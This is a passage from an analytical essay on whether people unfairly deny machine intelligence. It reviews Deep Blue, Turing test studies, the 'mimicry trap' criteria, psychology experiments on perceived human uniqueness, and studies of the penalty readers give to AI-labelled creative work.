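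However, pride doesn't explain who credited Deep Blue with intelligence and who didn't. Kasparov had more to lose than anyone, yet he wrote in his Time article *THE DAY THAT I SENSED A NEW KIND OF INTELLIGENCE* that he got his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence" when Deep Blue offered a pawn in that first game. He called the move "extremely human". He was less generous in 1997, when he hinted after losing the second game that a person had helped the machine. IBM stood to gain if people thought highly of its computer, but *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* reports that IBM presented Deep Blue as a cruncher of possibilities with no insight, and that Bill Gates described it the same way.

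Hofstadter's later change of view also suggests that denial is too simple an explanation. In an interview quoted in a forum post, *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, he described his terror at the progress of AI and his fear that it would make humanity "a small, almost insignificant phenomenon". He plainly still cared about human standing, but he raised his estimate of the machines.

### The Turing test

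Critics rejected chess as a test of machine intelligence long before a machine could play it well. According to Gonçalves, Turing was at first content to use chess as a testbed. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected. Turing's critics dismissed chess as bound by rules. They regarded language as the hallmark of thinking and were sure that machines would never master it. Turing took up their challenge and proposed a test of conversation in his 1950 paper.

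Seventy-five years later, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at once for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen registered their plan in advance and recruited two groups, students at the University of California San Diego and paid volunteers online. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. In a later replication, the conversations lasted 15 minutes.

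When prompted to play a particular human character, GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators that it, rather than the real human, was the person 73% of the time, significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, reached 56% with the same prompt. Without the character, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows a short script, got 23%, and GPT-4o, which also had no character to play, got 21%.

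These figures are hard to read as a measurement of intelligence. Telling GPT-4.5 to play a character doubled its score without making it better at solving anything. A script from the 1960s did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write software. Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, and that seeing how they passed the test "forces us to rethink what it measures". He now thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

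Jones and Bergen had already noted the test's known limitations as a test of intelligence in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), so Bergen doesn't seem to have changed the rules after the event. In that earlier study, GPT-4 at its best convinced people it was human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for actual humans. Participants based their judgements mainly on writing style (35%) and social and emotional traits (27%), and Jones and Bergen inferred that intelligence, narrowly conceived, isn't enough to pass.

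Others had objected far earlier. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA partly to see whether people would attribute intelligence to a very simple program, and many did. Gonçalves recounts that in 1995 Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a talk called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful", and Minsky urged the sponsor of an annual chatbot contest to revoke his "stupid prize". These people can't have rejected the test because a machine had passed it.

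To show that someone has moved the goalposts, we need evidence that the same person accepted the standard and later rejected it. Gilestro writes that after the 2025 result, many people who had treated the Turing test as a meaningful threshold redescribed it as measuring deception or fluency, but names none of them. If one group set the standard and a different group rejected it, nobody has been inconsistent, though it can look that way to a researcher who has spent years trying to satisfy "the critics". Geoffrey Jefferson and Polanyi, for example, helped set this standard but died decades before a machine could meet it.

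Gonçalves defends the test by arguing that Turing wanted a machine that had learned from experience, and would have excluded one built specially to pass. In 1951 Turing called it a "gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it automatically took on an intended form. GPT-4.5's result is ambiguous by that standard. It learned language from text, which is close to what Turing hoped for, but it won the game only with instructions that people had written for the test.

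Gonçalves also asks who, before LLMs, would have claimed that learning and using language requires no intelligence. Some people now do, such as the computer scientist Hector Zenil, who says in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that we used to think language might need intelligence, but LLMs have shown it can be mastered without it. This claim has the same form as Hofstadter's remark about chess, so it also needs supporting evidence, in this case that LLMs lack the wider ability.

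Zenil's team gave models problems in abstraction and prediction and gradually made the problems more complex. The models did badly, and some newer ones did worse than their predecessors. He concludes that they patch together what they have seen before and can't do anything new when that runs out. Yet in the same interview he says that systems built on LLMs have recently solved 50-year-old mathematical problems "in a very creative way", and he gives part of the credit to the symbolic reasoning programs connected to them. He may be right to divide the credit this way, but it makes the case against the combined system much weaker than Davis's case against Deep Blue, which could not say what checkmate was.

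### The mimicry trap

Gilestro offers a general method for telling fair discounting from unfair. Someone is in what Gilestro calls the mimicry trap when they commit beforehand to the view that some kind of entity can't have an ability, see the entity do something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, and then reclassify that evidence as imitation, contamination or surface pattern-matching so that the original view survives. Each of these steps can be reasonable alone, but together they form a trap because no possible evidence could change the verdict.

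Gilestro proposes seven tests for detecting this. Failing any one of the first three is enough for a diagnosis. The other four describe moves that may be fair in a single case and become suspicious only when someone makes them wholesale.

| Test | Question for the sceptic | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | No result could, or the sceptic drops each criterion once a machine meets it |
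| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality one that nobody could observe? | The outputs match those of an intelligent agent, but some "essence" is lacking |
| Ontological precedence | Does the conclusion follow from what the entity is? | The verdict is fixed before anyone looks at the evidence |
| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to humans? | Machines and living things face different standards |
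| Goal-post | Did the criterion change after a machine met it? | The sceptic dismisses a benchmark they used to accept |
| Mechanism | Do you object to how it was done, or to what was done? | The sceptic dismisses a performance because of the process behind it |
| Contamination | Does having learned something count against the learner? | Training disqualifies a machine, but schooling doesn't disqualify a person |

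An LLM that has seen an exam's answers during training may only be recalling them, so checking for overlap is good practice. Gilestro praises a 2026 project in which a system built on Google's Gemini worked through 700 open problems from a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures and found apparently new solutions to five. Its developers searched the system's reasoning for signs that it had reproduced a published proof from its training data. The objection that a system has seen the answers becomes unfair when a critic raises it against every result, whether or not anyone has checked for overlap, and won't say what check would be enough.

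Gilestro condenses the first three tests into one challenge. If LLMs keep improving as they have for five years, until they match or exceed human experts on new kinds of problem, at what point would you concede that this is no longer mimicry? An acceptable answer must describe a test that somebody could run and that would count equally for a human or an animal that passed. The sceptic must also give the answer before the evidence arrives, and change their verdict if the machine passes. In Gilestro's view, sceptics who can do this are "doing science" and may be right. Gilestro accepts doubts about whether an LLM's words are anchored in the world, or whether it has goals of its own, when the person raising them can say what would settle them.

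This is a good question to put to a sceptic, but the chess case shows that the last condition is too strict. Hofstadter named a criterion in advance, so the rule, taken literally, would have obliged him to call Deep Blue generally intelligent in 1997, which would have been wrong. Sometimes a passed test shows that the criterion was bad, and people need to be able to say so. It seems reasonable to let them, provided they point to a new fact that anyone can check, such as the unanswered question about the bishop, and then name a better criterion. They deserve less patience if they have already done this several times in a row.

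The philosopher John Searle, by contrast, had argued since 1980 that running a program can't amount to understanding, and in 1996 he told the Times that "in order to get human intelligence, you've got to be conscious". He never moved the goalposts, because nothing a computer did at chess could have met his standard. The goalpost test therefore flags Hofstadter, who was following the evidence, but not Searle, who was consistent for decades and is flagged by the first three tests. Gilestro seems right to give those three more weight. Even so, Searle may have been making a claim about consciousness rather than about what Deep Blue could do. Gilestro suggests asking critics why the property they have in mind belongs to intelligence and not to consciousness or something else, which at least makes the disagreement explicit.

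The method works less well on people who aren't there to answer. Gilestro applies it to published arguments and marks several as unfalsifiable because their authors never say what would change their minds, though most authors don't, on any subject. One of the papers compared six LLMs with non-experts at rating the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with professional raters 85% to 97% of the time and the people did no better than chance, yet the paper described the models as producing an illusion of knowledge. Gilestro has good grounds to complain of a double standard there, but would have to ask the researchers to show that no evidence could change their minds. Gilestro is harshest on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's argument that AI has agency without intelligence, but offers to withdraw the charge if someone supplies a criterion.

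All seven tests are aimed at sceptics, although enthusiasts can be just as hard to persuade. Late in the paper, Gilestro does suggest asking which failures should lower our opinion of a system. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat both sides alike. They complain that "human-level intelligence" is a standard that shifts when machines reach it. They also argue that neither success on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, nor one bizarre failure is enough to show whether a system has broad ability. On their view, intelligence has a great many dimensions and there is no correct way to combine them, so no single test is an adequate measure of it.

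### Mathematicians and machine proofs

If attachment to intelligence makes people deny what machines can do, mathematicians should be among the most likely to do so. They have spent years acquiring a rare intellectual skill, and much of their standing depends on it. Turing expected intellectuals to feel most threatened. AI's achievements in 2026 gave mathematicians many chances to deny what it could do.

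Gilestro thinks people have dismissed tests once a machine did well on them, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems, and mathematicians verified its proofs. But someone can accept the proofs and still doubt how much the result shows, because an olympiad is only a proxy for research, since the people who set the problems already know the answers.

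Open problems are closer to research. Nautilus reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a roughly 60-year-old Erdős problem about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The model supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians verified it. Mathematicians also verified the five solutions from the Gemini project, and somebody later rewrote one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

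So the experts judged the proofs fairly, by reading them and saying that they were correct. These results would also be harder to dismiss than Deep Blue's. A model can't look up the answer to a question that nobody has answered, although it may combine published ideas, as mathematicians do. The systems also aren't narrow in the way Deep Blue was, since Price worked with a general chatbot.

The experts' acceptance of these proofs is only limited evidence that they judge machines without pride. Mathematics leaves unusually little room for wishful thinking about whether a result is right, because others can check each step, and a mathematician who rejected a valid proof would soon look foolish. In chess, similarly, nobody denied that Deep Blue had won, and people argued only about what the win showed. A mathematician can likewise accept every line of a machine's proof and then decide that the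 problem was easier than everyone had thought, or that solving it took patience rather than insight. Pride could affect those judgements without affecting whether the proof is accepted.

The mathematicians' behaviour refutes the strong claim that people with a lot invested in a skill can't recognise it in a machine. The weaker claim, that investment biases their judgement when the evidence is ambiguous, is still open. One way to test it would be to ask mathematicians, and equally well-informed people who care less about mathematics, to predict which open problems AI will solve in the next year. If pride distorts judgement, the mathematicians should underestimate AI more often than the other group.

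## Do advances in AI change what people call essential to being human?

Hofstadter thought less of chess once a computer could play it at championship level, but one person's change of mind doesn't show whether machines generally have this effect. Psychologists have tested this by giving people news about AI and then asking them which traits matter most to being human.

### How a group responds to a rival

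Most of these experiments are based on social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. According to the theory, people identify with groups and define their own group partly by contrast with others. If another group comes to resemble theirs, they may feel a distinctiveness threat, the sense that the two groups are becoming harder to tell apart.

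When another group outperforms their own, people can join it or compete to regain the lead. Neither helps much against AI, since nobody can leave the human species and practice will no longer let a grandmaster beat the best chess programs. But people can also change which traits they consider important, which psychologists call social creativity. Supporters of a losing football club, for example, may decide that trophies matter less than they used to think, or that loyalty matters more.

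People can engage in social creativity while judging their rival accurately. The supporters who praise loyalty usually know their team's results. Similarly, a person who decides that logic isn't central to being human, because computers are logical too, is recognising what computers can do. By contrast, the third step of the claim about human attachment to intelligence requires a distorted belief about what machines can do.

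In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (2020), Cha, Baek and colleagues applied the theory to the board game go, after an AI program had defeated a human champion. Their preliminary study found that the defeat threatened people's sense of humans as rational and refined. They predicted that people would make up for the loss by placing more value on "alternative" human attributes.

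### Santoro and Monin's AI Effect

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, became interested in the subject while AlphaGo was beating the world's best go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they thought people sounded defensive about such milestones and kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do. Santoro and Monin published five studies in 2023, with 5,111 participants in total.

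They began with a list of 20 human attributes, half of which they thought humans share with AI:

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Shared with AI | logic, language, communication, memory, calculation, following rules, prediction, face recognition, hearing sounds, registering temperature |
| Distinctive to humans | beliefs, desires, personality, humour, morality, spirituality, culture, relationships, love, happiness |

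To check the division into shared and distinctive attributes, researchers asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each attribute. Respondents saw a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large gap on the distinctive ones.

In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read an article about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin called this the AI Effect, although it differs from the AI effect that Tesler and others complained about.

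The researchers ran further studies to test whether any article that makes a non-human thing seem human would have the same effect, and whether participants had guessed what result was wanted. The effect persisted, and a brief mention of progress in AI was enough to produce it. "Every time we mentioned advances in AI, we got this bump," Monin told Simmons.

Santoro and Monin also predicted that people would rate the shared attributes as less essential, but participants who had read about AI considered logic and language just as essential to being human as other participants did. This counts against the idea that people protect their status by devaluing whatever machines have mastered. AI researchers complain that people move the goalposts by devaluing what machines can do and giving more weight to other traits, but these participants did only the latter.

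The increase does not by itself show that anyone felt threatened, because reading about AI may bring a comparison to mind and make the traits that differ between humans and AI stand out. Similarly, a British person who has just read about Italy may be more likely to mention rain when asked what Britain is like. A participant who raises their rating of how essential humour is to being human has also made no error about machines, since that rating has no correct answer.

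The list of distinctively human traits also depends on what humans are compared with. Aristotle set perception aside when he looked for the human function, because horses and oxen have it. Dogs plausibly have desires, and many animals form relationships, so these traits separate humans from software but not from other animals. Monin told Simmons that people used to point to language, reason and logic when they contrasted humans with animals.

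In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made LLMs widely known. They wonder whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened. Under their theory, if people come to believe that machines have a sense of humour, news about AI should stop raising the importance people give to humour, but should still raise the importance they give to whatever they think machines lack.

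### Agency after reading about capable robots

In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported the decrease that Santoro and Monin had expected but did not find. As is common in psychology, they divided mental abilities into agency (the capacity to think and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). Their three experiments had 920 participants, all Chinese.

Experiment 1 had 240 participants in three groups. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT and Ernie Bot, a Chinese chatbot, had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another read that robots were still at an early stage of development, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the robot dog Spot as examples. The third group read nothing. All participants then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

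The average was 4.65 after reading about capable robots, 5.01 with no text and 5.20 after reading about weak robots. Psychologists often report the difference between two averages in standard deviations, as an effect size *d*, where about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The group that read about capable robots scored lower than the group with no text (*d* = 0.46) and the group that read about weak robots (*d* = 0.59). The difference between the other two groups could have been due to chance.

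Xu and colleagues concluded that people consider agency less important to humanity when they believe robots have a lot of it. But participants compared humans with robots, answering the question "which are more essential for humans versus robots?" A lower score could therefore mean that they thought agency had become more essential to robots, even if they thought it was just as essential to humans as before.

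A made-up calculation shows how this could happen. Let *H* be how essential someone thinks planning is for humans and *R* how essential they think it is for robots. Suppose the answer they give is

4 + (*H* − *R*) / 4,

so that equal values of *H* and *R* produce the middle of the scale. Someone with *H* = 6 who reads about vacuum cleaners and settles on *R* = 2 will answer 5. If the same person reads about ChatGPT and settles on *R* = 4, they will answer 4.5. Planning is as essential to humans as it ever was in this person's opinion, yet the score has fallen by about as much as it did in the experiment.

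In Experiment 2, with 350 participants, Xu and colleagues tried to show that distinctiveness threat caused the change. Participants who read about capable robots scored higher on a threat questionnaire than those who read about weak ones (5.10 versus 4.09 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.84). They again gave agency lower scores, while their scores for experience did not differ reliably. Xu and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. The estimated path through threat was −0.082 (95% confidence interval −0.179 to −0.008). The interval only just excludes zero, so the evidence that threat carried part of the effect is weak.

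It is also unclear whether the questionnaire measured anything most people would call a threat. Participants rated their agreement with three statements, one of which was that robots blur the boundaries between humans and machines. The statements measure distinctiveness threat as psychologists define it, but agreeing with them doesn't show that the respondent minds. Someone who has just learned that robots can plan and converse might sensibly agree that the boundary has blurred, and also call agency less specific to humans, without being defensive.

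Mediation analysis can't show that the intermediate variable is a cause, so Experiment 3 manipulated the threat directly. All 330 participants read about progress in robots. Half then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to show that they had agency similar to ours. The rest read that it wasn't, because the mechanisms behind it were fundamentally different. The first group reported more threat and gave agency slightly lower scores (*p* = 0.034, which works out to about *d* = 0.24). Experience scores again hardly changed.

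This effect is small, and the texts differed in more than the threat they posed. One group read that robots have humanlike agency, and the other read that they don't. The first group may have placed agency a little nearer the robot end of a scale from robots to humans simply because they believed what they read.

### Do the two papers conflict?

The results appear to be opposites. Santoro and Monin found that ratings of machine-like traits stayed the same and ratings of distinctively human ones rose, whereas Xu and colleagues found that ratings of agency fell and ratings of experience stayed the same. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy. They also acknowledge that Cha and colleagues, like Santoro and Monin, found no change in ratings of the traits that AI threatens.

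Xu and colleagues suggest that Santoro and Monin asked about the wrong traits. People have long regarded computation and the detection of sounds as things machines do, so the importance of those traits may have had little room to fall. This can't be the whole explanation, because Santoro and Monin's list of traits shared with machines also includes logic, language and communicating, and Xu and colleagues used communication too. Xu and colleagues also counted morality as part of agency, which robots are acquiring, while Santoro and Monin listed it as distinctive to humans.

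Xu and colleagues point to the comparison groups to explain the findings on traits that machines seem to lack. Santoro and Monin compared people who had read about AI with people who had not. In Xu and colleagues' Experiment 2, everybody read about robots of some kind, which may have raised the importance of feeling equally in both groups. This explanation is plausible, but Xu and colleagues did not test it. Their Experiment 1 included a group that read nothing, but participants in that experiment rated only agency.

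A simpler explanation for the disagreement over machine-like traits is that the researchers asked different questions. Santoro and Monin asked how essential a trait is to being human, while Xu and colleagues asked whether it is more essential for humans or for robots. Learning that a robot can reason could change the second answer without changing the first, as in the made-up calculation. If so, the papers don't conflict on this point, and neither has shown that people devalue thinking because machines can do it. A researcher could test this explanation by having the same participants rate each trait separately for humans and for robots.

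### When machines make people seem less human

Social identity theory predicts that people will defend the boundary between humans and machines. But people might also come to see the two as more alike and then judge humans more like machines, which psychologists call assimilation. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) found signs of assimilation when machines appeared to have social and emotional abilities.

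In their first study, 195 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour (running and jumping over obstacles). Those who saw it dance credited it with more of a mind. They were also somewhat more willing to support harsh working conditions for people, such as replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their every movement with a wristband. On a seven-point scale, their average support was 3.04, compared with 2.64 in the parkour group (*d* = 0.38).

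A second study, with 451 participants, showed that the effect could reverse. Kim and McGill used the same videos but told some participants that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Participants then rated how well descriptions such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot" fitted people in general. Dancing by the ordinary robot made people seem less human (dehumanisation scores of 3.32 against 2.99), while dancing by the robot with X-ray vision made them seem more human (2.83 against 3.16). Kim and McGill propose that we include a moderately humanlike machine in our picture of what humans are like, but contrast humans with a machine that has alien powers.

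That explanation might also fit Santoro and Monin's result, if an article about an AI "revolution" led readers to contrast humans with machines. Threat does not seem to explain what Kim and McGill found. They asked participants whether the robot made people like them less important, which is a closer measure of threat than a question about blurred boundaries. Accounting for the answers did not change the result.

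Their third study is the most relevant to intelligence. Its 651 participants each read about one of three fictitious medical services: a virtual therapist that responded to subtle emotions, an expert diagnostic program, or a program that only analysed questionnaires. The therapist raised dehumanisation scores to 3.12, compared with 2.86 for the questionnaire program. The diagnostic program scored 2.92, too close to the questionnaire program to count as a difference, although participants did credit it with more agency. It seems that an intelligent machine made people seem less human only if it also appeared to understand feelings.

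In a fourth study, Kim and McGill asked 280 participants to place AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human). Participants who first read an article claiming that AI had astonishing emotional abilities placed AI at 41 and the person at 78. Those who read about AI's emotional limits placed AI at 27 and the person at 83. All participants then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card in a prize draw. About 65% of those who had read about emotionally capable AI picked Amazon, compared with 52% of the others.

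These effects are small, and most come from judgements people made minutes after watching a video or reading a short text. They are still evidence that people don't always respond to a humanlike machine by thinking more of humans and less of the machine. Kim and McGill's participants thought more of the machine and less of people.

### AI use and belief in human uniqueness

Surveys can detect longer-term associations with AI use, but they can't easily separate cause from effect. For *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024. Participants rated both humans and AI from 0 to 10 on their capacity to plan and act on purpose, and on their capacity to feel. Perceived human uniqueness was the human rating minus the AI rating.

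The average gap was about 3.8 points for planning and acting and 6.0 points for feeling, so these teenagers evidently saw feeling as the bigger difference between humans and AI. This complicates the claim's first step, that people treat intelligence as the mark of being human. If many people now distinguish humans from machines by feeling, a machine that proves a theorem may not threaten them much.

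Teenagers who used AI more perceived smaller gaps between humans and AI. With each extra point on a five-point scale of AI use, ratings of AI were 0.70 points higher for agency and 0.87 points higher for experience, while ratings of humans were about the same. This looks like the opposite of denial, but some of these teenagers may have been crediting AI with too much, since those who used AI more also tended to see minds in non-human things generally, agreeing, for instance, that the wind has intentions. Pan and colleagues point out that teenagers who already believed AI had a mind may also have been more inclined to use it.

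Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people about their own minds before and after they read answers written by an LLM. Afterwards, participants considered agency and experience less uniquely human, but rated their own agency and experience higher. The sample was small, with 133 participants according to pilyoung's summary, *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*. pilyoung suggests that people may be protecting their self-image. If so, they did it without insisting that only humans have these abilities.

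People can also feel closer to humanity without believing that it is unique. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, found that people with more experience of AI identified more strongly with humankind in three samples of 806, 886 and 981 people. In the largest sample, the association remained when the researchers controlled for how threatening people found AI. Social identity theory predicts that an outside group will make people more aware of their own, so these people may have become more conscious of being human without feeling that AI threatened their status.

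*Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) reports that people who believe more strongly in human uniqueness are less willing to use generative AI, and suggests that they are protecting their identity. But willingness is a poor measure of what someone thinks a machine can do. An illustrator may refuse to use an image generator because it works well, while someone else may avoid a chatbot because they know it makes mistakes. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) similarly notes that aversion to today's robots may reflect reasonable inferences about their real limitations.

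### Does the threat change beliefs about ability?

Most of this evidence concerns the second step of the claim, that progress in machines threatens people's attachment to intelligence. News about AI can change which traits people emphasise and make the boundary between humans and machines seem less firm, but it is less clear that people find this threatening. Much less research has examined the third step, that threat distorts what people believe machines can do.

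To check their method, Xu and colleagues asked participants how far robots possess abilities such as planning and thought. In Experiment 1, the ratings were 5.18 after the text about capable robots, 4.41 with no text and 3.06 after the text about weak robots. In Experiment 2, the group that read about capable robots again rated robots' abilities much higher than the other group did, and felt more strongly that the boundary was fading. So these participants largely accepted what they read about robots' abilities, even when it was threatening. They might have given even higher ratings if they had not felt threatened, but the experiments were not designed to test this.

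Simmons also mentions that the 200 people whom Santoro and Monin asked about their list rated humans as more capable than AI of all 20 attributes, including doing computations and remembering things. For arithmetic, at least, this looks like a mistake, since a calculator is faster and more accurate than any person. But respondents may have understood computation more broadly, to include working out which sum a problem calls for. The survey was designed to sort the attributes and did not compare threatened people with unthreatened ones, so we can't tell from the ratings whether threat was responsible.

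Research on zero-sum beliefs, the assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss, addresses denial more directly. Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis, in *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, studied whether people believe that more autonomy for machines means less for themselves. Jiaqian Wang (2026), in *Defending Human Identity*, a poster at the Association for Psychological Science convention in Barcelona, reported ten studies in which zero-sum beliefs about humans and AI made people see AI as a greater threat to human identity, which made them averse to it. Wang says that this threat triggers two defences, "competence denial" and "identification refusal". The effect was stronger when AI was superior and when humans and AI shared the task, and weaker when the task was dangerous.

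The result for dangerous tasks could be a clue to people's motives. Danger doesn't make a machine less able to do a job, but it may make people less keen to keep the job for themselves. But people also have a practical reason to send a machine into a burning building, whatever they think of its abilities.

Only an abstract of Wang's work is public, and it does not define competence denial or give any figures. If threatened participants rated AI below its measured performance, and unthreatened participants did not, Wang has found the error that the third step requires. If the threatened participants only rated AI lower than the others did, the others may have overrated it.

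## Do people mark work down because a machine made it?

A more direct way to look for unfair judgements is a source-label experiment, in which everyone judges the same work but some believe a human made it and others believe a machine did.

### One work, two labels

*Know Your Author* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for an "AI penalty" comes from comparing different works. If readers prefer a poet's poem to one by ChatGPT, they may be prejudiced against machines, or the poet's poem may be better. The study instead used two short pieces of fiction from a single AI system and randomly assigned each a human label, an AI label or no label. Because the text stays the same and random assignment spreads people who dislike AI evenly across the groups, a reliable difference in ratings has to come from the label.

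People marked work down for being machine-made before LLMs existed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research in which readers rated news articles more favourably if they believed a human had written them, although the computer-written versions had scored higher on credibility when readers didn't know the source. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes similar results for fiction, where readers struggled to tell AI stories from human ones and often rated the AI stories higher until they learned the source.

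An AI label can only affect people's ratings if they notice it. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a German experiment in which an AI label on nutrition advice made little difference. But only about 42% of the people who read the AI-labelled text remembered any mention of a source. If only those readers had marked the text down, the average penalty would have been less than half of theirs.

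### Belief in human creativity

*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments on art with 1,708 participants. In one, according to UBC's *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity*, people saw two paintings and were told that one was by a human and the other by AI. In another, they listened to two pieces of music. The researchers had assigned the labels at random, and both works in a pair came from the same kind of maker. Participants preferred whichever work they believed was human. They thought the AI-labelled work was less creative, felt less awe at it, and would pay less for it.

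The gap was wider among people who believed more strongly that creativity is uniquely human. Millet and colleagues conclude that marking down AI art seems to protect a worldview in which only humans create. Guanzhong Du, one of the team, told UBC that learning that AI can be creative "may be very threatening" to people with this belief.

The size of the penalty for computer art varies with people's beliefs about human nature, which is what we would expect if attachment to human uniqueness causes the penalty. If people simply found computer art ugly, there would be no obvious reason for those beliefs to matter.

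But this doesn't prove that attachment is the cause. Nobody assigned these beliefs at random, so people who hold them may differ in other ways, such as knowing more artists or having used AI less. The belief alone could also produce the result, without any feeling. Someone who thinks that only humans can be creative has to give a machine's painting a low creativity score to be consistent. The study measured what people believed about creativity, and a person can believe that humans are unique without caring much whether it's true.

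### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest test of the penalty, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of the experiments, people read a poem or story by ChatGPT and rated it after being told that either an AI or a person wrote it. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* puts the average penalty at 6.2%. A story that scored 5.0 out of 7 under a human label would score about 4.7 under an AI label.

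An effect this small is easy to miss. The same three researchers had reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (March 2023) that disclosing the use of AI made no meaningful difference. They later suggested that people may have responded differently while ChatGPT was still new.

Having found the penalty, they tried to get rid of it:

- They varied the writing, using poetry and prose, first and third person, different emotional tones, and characters who were humans, animals, aliens or robots. Some versions seemed to help in one experiment, but not reliably in the next.
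- They asked some participants to judge objective quality and coherence instead of artistry. The penalty stayed about the same.
- They had participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities, which did not help either.
- They gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. This made the penalty worse in one experiment, but two repeats with similar designs did not confirm it.
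- They described the work as a collaboration between a person and an AI. Participants marked it down about as much as work by an AI alone.

In the last experiment, 1,572 people read stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022. They also rated these stories lower when the stories had an AI label, so the penalty can't be a reaction to a flaw peculiar to ChatGPT's prose.

In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), Manav Raj says of the penalty, "We really tried at different points to 'break' it." His team found no consistent difference in the penalty between people who were familiar with AI tools and people who weren't. This counts against Turing's poor-sample explanation, which predicts a smaller penalty among people who have used better machines.

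### Explanations other than pride

Reading an article about AI's emotional abilities didn't shrink the penalty, even though Raj and his colleagues had checked beforehand that the article raised people's opinion of those abilities. If readers marked the writing down simply because they expected machines to write worse, which was a reasonable expectation in early 2023, the article should have reduced the penalty.

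Another possibility is that readers want an author to have experienced what the work describes. A poem about regret may move them less if they think its author has never regretted anything. This explanation predicts a larger penalty for first-person writing and a smaller one for stories about aliens, since no author has lived as an alien. The results for first-person writing were weak and inconsistent. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not when the researchers repeated it with revised stories. Readers thought an AI author understood human feelings less well, and in several experiments the penalty disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this.

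People also value things that took work to make, and an AI can write a story in seconds. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), tested whether apparent effort affects how people judge art. They told 60 students in Shanghai about SuperPainter, an invented model said to have taken four years and 500 million yuan to develop and to need 30 to 40 minutes for each picture. The students then rated pictures labelled as the work of a human artist, SuperPainter or an ordinary AI, though AI had made them all. They thought the humans had worked hardest and the ordinary AI least, and their ratings for creativity, beauty and refinement followed the same order. But they did not like the pictures labelled as SuperPainter's any better than those labelled as the ordinary AI's.

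The story about SuperPainter increased its apparent effort, but a model that cost 500 million yuan also sounds like a better one, so the students may have been responding to expected quality. The researchers could have separated the two by adding a model that cost just as much but finished each picture in a second.

Raj and his colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation. Participants considered AI-labelled writing less authentic, and in every experiment that measured authenticity, adjusting for it made the penalty statistically undetectable. This is their most consistent result, but it may explain less than it seems to. For many readers, an authentic poem is a person's sincere expression, so calling a poem inauthentic may be close to saying that a machine wrote it. The adjustment also can't show whether the dislike or the judgement of inauthenticity came first, since a reader who dislikes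 a story may call it inauthentic for that reason.

Finally, people may object to AI art on ethical grounds, because companies trained the models on artists' work without permission or because the models could put artists out of work. Someone with this objection may give an AI picture a low score in protest. An experimenter could test this by telling half the participants that every artist whose work went into the model had agreed and been paid.

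### Does threat make the penalty larger?

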